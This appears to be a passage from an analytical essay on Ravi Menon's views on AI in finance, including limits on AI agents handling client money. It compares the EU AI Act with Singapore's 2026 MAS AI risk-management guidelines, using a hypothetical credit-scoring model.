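Menon's statements since leaving MAS are his own views, not MAS policy. At the Singapore FinTech Festival in November 2024, in *A Global Network to Foster Innovation in Financial Services*, Menon (2024) repeated the four problems he had described in Paris, in almost the same words. Generative AI had arrived since then, and banks were using it to detect fraud and review contracts, but he still posed the problems mostly as questions. He said GFTN's conferences would bring people together to discuss them.

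Menon was more definite about accountability. "You cannot charge a machine for negligence in a court of law," he said, so there has to be a person to charge. This applies the 2018 principle that people are accountable for what AI decides. The principle is harder to apply to the kind of lending he had described a few minutes earlier, in which Ant International, a digital payments company, was assessing loan applicants with deep learning models that analyse thousands of data points from their online behaviour.

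If a model like that wrongly rejected thousands of people, a court might consider whether the engineer who built it, the manager who approved it or the director who oversaw them both had been negligent. It would normally have to find that the person had failed to take reasonable care. The director could answer that nobody knew how to validate a model that keeps changing, which is the difficulty Menon had imagined for boards in 2018. The court would then have to punish someone for something she could not control, or punish no one.

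Naming a responsible person therefore works only if the firm keeps its AI within limits that the person can supervise, and sets those limits before anything goes wrong. Menon did not draw this conclusion in 2024, but his advice on AI agents two years later is consistent with it.

### Limits on AI agents

On 6 February 2026, in Bhubaneswar, India, Menon called for AI that supports human judgement and does not replace it. The speech, *Technology for Jobs, Inclusion, and Dignity* (Menon, 2026), was about jobs and training, and one of its examples was a rural health worker who diagnoses common illnesses with the help of an AI tool. Less than three weeks later, in Tokyo, he described AI agents that can take over entire workflows, including compliance monitoring, fraud detection and trading surveillance. He called AI a "strategic necessity" for Japan, which is short of workers. The two speeches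 are difficult to reconcile, because an agent that runs all of a bank's fraud detection will replace at least some human judgement.

The Tokyo speech, *The Gold in the Cracks* (2026), also contains his clearest statement on how to regulate AI agents. He said rules should focus on outcomes rather than prescribe every technical detail. He admitted such rules are harder to design, but he thought they would last longer and give firms the confidence to invest. This is the "smart regulation" of 2015 applied to a new technology. The case for it is stronger for AI agents than it was for bankers' pay, because a detailed technical rule about agents could be out of date within months.

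In *Life, Finance, and the Quantum Universe* (2026), delivered in Perth that March, Menon warned that with quantum computers "the cost of being late could be greater than the cost of being early", and added that this is often the case in finance. He had not said this in 2016. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects financial data. Criminals can copy encrypted data now and read it when the machines are good enough, so a regulator that waits for the first break-in will be too late to protect that data. Menon was not talking about AI, and one remark about encryption does not mean he had abandoned the materiality test. But the same reasoning applies to any harm that arrives too quickly to correct, including the trading crash he had imagined in 2018.

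At an HSBC investment summit in Singapore on 17 November 2026, Menon said that banks and wealth managers must set strict limits on how far AI agents can act on their own with clients' money, according to Tan (2026) in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*. He expected agents to bring investors significant gains, but he thought existing financial safeguards might not contain the risks, because agents can make decisions and carry out transactions quickly and independently. He proposed five pillars for governing them, under the acronym ALPHA.

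Menon mainly compared an AI agent to a human portfolio manager. A family office, a firm that manages one rich family's wealth, may hire an outside manager who does not need approval for each trade. The manager normally works under a mandate, which might rule out certain assets or cap the share of the portfolio in any one company. Menon asked why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries" than an experienced professional. A bank could set similar limits for an agent and add others that a human manager rarely needs, such as a maximum number of trades per minute or a loss at which the agent must stop.

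Menon now wants limits before harm occurs, at least for AI agents that handle clients' money. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the materiality test applied to the unregulated sector, whereas banks and wealth managers already have licences and duties to their clients. He was also addressing the firms, not asking MAS for a new law, and he had already put responsibility on boards and management in 2016. On this reading, his two 2026 positions are consistent, because a regulator can state the outcome it wants and leave each firm to set strict numerical limits on its own agents.

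The comparison with a portfolio manager works well for protecting a single client but less well for protecting the market. A firm that loses a client's money may lose the client too, so it has some reason to control its agents. But while human managers with similar mandates still disagree about what to buy, a thousand agents built on the same AI model may read the same news the same way and sell within the same second, each within its limits. That is close to the crash Menon described in San Francisco. No bank can see what its competitors' agents are about to do, and a bank that slowed its own agents' selling might only take a larger loss than the others. Exchanges and regulators have to prevent that kind of crash, however carefully each firm writes its mandates.

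## How the approach compares with the EU AI Act

Menon appears not to have commented publicly on the EU AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024, so this section applies his argument to the act. The act places duties in advance on whole categories of AI, including the models that banks use to assess borrowers, whereas MAS began with voluntary principles.

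### What the act requires in finance

The act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as "social scoring" that penalises people in one part of life for unrelated behaviour in another, and allows high-risk uses under detailed conditions. Chatbot providers have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, while most other software, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

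In finance, the Act's high-risk category includes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It excludes fraud detection and does not mention trading programs or robo-advisers. A provider can sometimes show that a listed system's role is too limited to make it high-risk, for example because it only sorts documents. That exception never applies to systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring models.

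The act does little about the kind of trading crash that Menon imagined in 2018. The EU deals with that danger through securities law, which since 2018 has required algorithmic trading firms to test their systems and set limits on them, and exchanges to be able to halt trading. But the act would probably cover Ping An's system for spotting dishonest borrowers, because its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring people's intentions from their faces. The act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not in lending, so a European lender could use such a system. It would be classed as high-risk, and the lender would have to tell customers about it.

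Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and let people oversee it. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is in use. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

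A firm that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. The act also requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox, alone or with other states. A firm that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the act, though it still has to pay for any damage it causes. MAS's sandbox mainly helps firms that cannot yet meet licence conditions, whereas the European ones mainly help firms work out how to comply.

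The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were not ready. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 and to give governments longer to set up sandboxes. A system already in use on the start date stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, so a French bank that launches a credit model in mid-2027 might avoid them for years.

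### Singapore's guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Within finance, they are therefore wider than the act's high-risk list, covering trading programs and fraud detection as well as lending. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations, which are that firms should oversee AI with clear lines of accountability, manage its risks throughout its life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that a bank remains accountable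 for third-party AI in the services it delivers.

The guidelines are "supervisory expectations", not law. Under MAS's general policy, a firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS can count the departure against the firm when assessing its risk. This makes the guidelines firmer than the FEAT principles, though customers still cannot enforce them.

MAS published draft guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the draft called for firm-wide inventories of AI, risk assessments, and controls from data management to testing and human oversight. Firms would rate each use of AI by the harm it could do, the complexity of the technology and how heavily they relied on it. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters called the draft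 "generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act". It added that the controls were detailed and would probably require major compliance work.

The timetable is the clearest change in the final version. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition, according to Linklaters. Firms now have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on life cycle controls and capability, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The later deadline covers the controls most likely to catch a biased lending model. Otherwise the final guidelines have the same four parts as the draft, which the law firm Baker McKenzie outlined in *Singapore*.

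Chia Der Jiun, who succeeded Menon as head of MAS, presented the draft as a continuation of earlier policy. In *Creating the future of finance*, a speech to that year's Singapore FinTech Festival, Chia (2025) said that MAS "did not run ahead of innovation with prescriptive regulation". It had spent more than two years studying the risks with the industry through the MindForge consortium. The guidelines would be "principles-based rather than prescriptive", and a handbook from the consortium would show firms how to apply them. For instance, the guidelines would require firms to assess how material each risk was, and the handbook would give examples. Menon had used materiality in 2016 to decide whether regulation should begin, whereas the draft uses it to decide how tightly a firm controls a system.

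Chia also said that financial firms had asked MAS for more regulatory clarity, and that the strength of their controls was one of the main things determining how fast they adopted AI. Menon had warned in 2016 that early rules might discourage adoption, but by 2025 at least some firms apparently found the lack of rules discouraging. Chia compared AI with the Mississippi, which helped trade but needed levees to prevent floods. The comparison fits the new guidelines better than it fits a policy of waiting, because levees must be built before a flood to be useful.

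The guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would be useful, according to Benicia Tan. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026), given on 18 November, MAS's chairman made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for finance, alongside preventing financial crime and lending to small businesses. Chia also discussed the safety of agents the next day in *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026). Tan Nai Lun reported on 17 November that Alvin Tan, a government minister, said Singapore wanted guardrails in finance but that they must be proportionate to the risk.

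### One loan model in Singapore and France

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model that approves or refuses consumer loans. It launches the model in Singapore and France in 2029, when both sets of requirements are due to apply in full.

In France, the law classifies the model as high-risk, whereas in Singapore the bank rates the risk itself. An honest bank would rate the risk as high, because the model affects thousands of people and the bank relies on it to make the decision. But a lower rating would mean less testing and paperwork, so the bank has a reason to underrate the risk, and MAS's supervisors would have to notice and object if it did.

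Before the French launch, the bank must check the model against the act's requirements, sign a declaration that the model complies and register it in an EU database. The bank must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority that enforces the act. In Singapore, MAS would expect the bank to test the model and to have senior people accountable for it, but would not require a signed declaration or an entry in a public register. Neither France nor Singapore requires an official or an outside auditor to approve the model before the bank uses it with customers.

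The French branch must write technical documentation covering the model's design, data and test results, and keep it for ten years. It must keep the model's logs for at least six months. The act lets banks store this material with the records that financial law already requires. In Singapore, the bank should list the model in its inventory and keep records of its assessment and controls, but how detailed those records are depends largely on the bank's own rating of the risk.

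The two approaches differ most in what they offer a rejected applicant. Under the act, she can demand a clear explanation of the model's role and the main reasons for the decision, if it significantly affects her and she believes it harms her fundamental rights. She can also complain to the authority. Other European laws give her further rights. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets a borrower assessed by an automated system ask for a person to intervene, explain the assessment and review the decision. The AI Act's postponement does not delay that right.

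Under Singapore's FEAT principles, a bank should explain and review its decision if a rejected applicant asks, but she cannot compel it to. Data protection law lets her request her personal data and correct mistakes in it, which helps if the model relied on a wrong address or an old debt. However, the law gives her no general right to learn why an automated system turned her down.

Finally, suppose a coding error has made the model reject women unfairly for a year. The French branch must correct the model or withdraw it. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including the ban on sex discrimination in services, counts as a serious incident, which the bank must normally report within 15 days of learning about it. The bank could also be fined. But the act gives the women no right to compensation, and the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so they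 would have to sue under other laws.

MAS could not fine a bank merely for departing from the guidelines, but it has other powers over firms it licenses. After repeated online service failures at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS made the bank hold more capital in 2022 and again in 2023. In November 2023, while Menon was still in charge, it barred DBS from acquiring new businesses for six months. Such penalties could matter more to a large bank than a €15 million fine.

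But the DBS failures were obvious because customers could not use their accounts. A woman the model wrongly rejected may assume she was a poor risk, and then no supervisor will hear from her. Rights to an explanation therefore help the regulator as well as the applicant, because some people who use them will find faults that inspectors missed.

### Flexible guidance and enforceable law

Singapore and the EU both regulate AI according to risk, but they differ in who classifies the risk, when duties begin and whether those duties are binding. The act is only partly prescriptive. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, and it sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's approval rates, so a French bank has to make some of the same judgements as a Singaporean one.

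A supporter of Menon's approach would say that lawmakers cannot predict which uses of AI will matter. The Commission's first draft of the act, in 2021, contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. The act does not mention AI agents by name. The industry handbook that accompanies MAS's guidelines can change whenever practice does, which Chia gave as a reason for having one. The delay in the act's technical standards is further evidence that detailed requirements are hard to write in advance.

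This argument works better for agents than for lending. Credit scoring was already on the high-risk list in the 2021 draft, and later developments in AI haven't made it a strange thing to include. Unfair refusal of loans is an old harm, and a refused borrower needs an explanation about as much whether the model is a simple formula or a neural network. MAS could make explanations mandatory, as it did with basic cyber security precautions.

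Singapore's approach has not been clearly faster than the EU's. Its controls on the AI life cycle are due ten months after the European duties for credit scoring, even though the EU delayed those duties. But MAS had voluntary principles from 2018, which had some value, especially at banks whose supervisors asked about them.

The case for the EU's approach is that it gives firms certainty and gives people rights they can use. A bank can see that its credit model is on the Act's list, and its competitors have to bear the same costs. Critics can fairly reply that the EU damaged this certainty when it agreed to postpone the duties less than three months before they were due, after careful firms had already spent money preparing. Compliance also costs a small lender more relative to its size than it costs a large bank, and some small lenders may give up useful models. These are good arguments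 for simpler paperwork and realistic dates, but weaker ones against giving borrowers an explanation, which costs little to provide if the bank understands its own model.

The delay and Singapore's new guidelines have brought the two systems closer together. The delay supports Menon's view that regulators can legislate before they are ready, though the EU only postponed the duties for credit scoring. Singapore's move supports his critics on a different point. MAS went from the FEAT principles, of which Linklaters counts 14, to guidelines with a detailed handbook. *From principles to practice*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this change as maturing supervision. Menon could reasonably answer that guidance should grow as a technology spreads and that MAS did what he recommended, but this would concede that short principles were not enough for long. The systems have not moved much closer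 on enforceable rights, where borrowers in Singapore are still much worse off.

MAS can rely on guidance partly because it regulates one sector. Every firm the guidelines cover already has a supervisor who can ask to see its models and put pressure on it. The AI Act also covers employers, schools and police forces, many of which have no comparable supervisor, so nobody would enforce similar guidelines across much of the European economy. The contrast is smaller for banks, because the national financial supervisor normally enforces the act. A French bank therefore has both close supervision and binding duties, and the supervision does not seem to make the duties unnecessary.

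Relying on supervision also leaves out lenders that MAS does not supervise. The Ministry of Law regulates Singapore's licensed moneylenders, which make small personal loans. If one of them bought the bank's credit model, MAS's guidelines would not apply to it, although its customers might be poorer than the bank's and have fewer alternatives. In France the act would apply to any business that used the model to assess consumers' creditworthiness. In this respect the act is closer than MAS's guidelines to the activity-based regulation that Menon proposed for payments in 2016.
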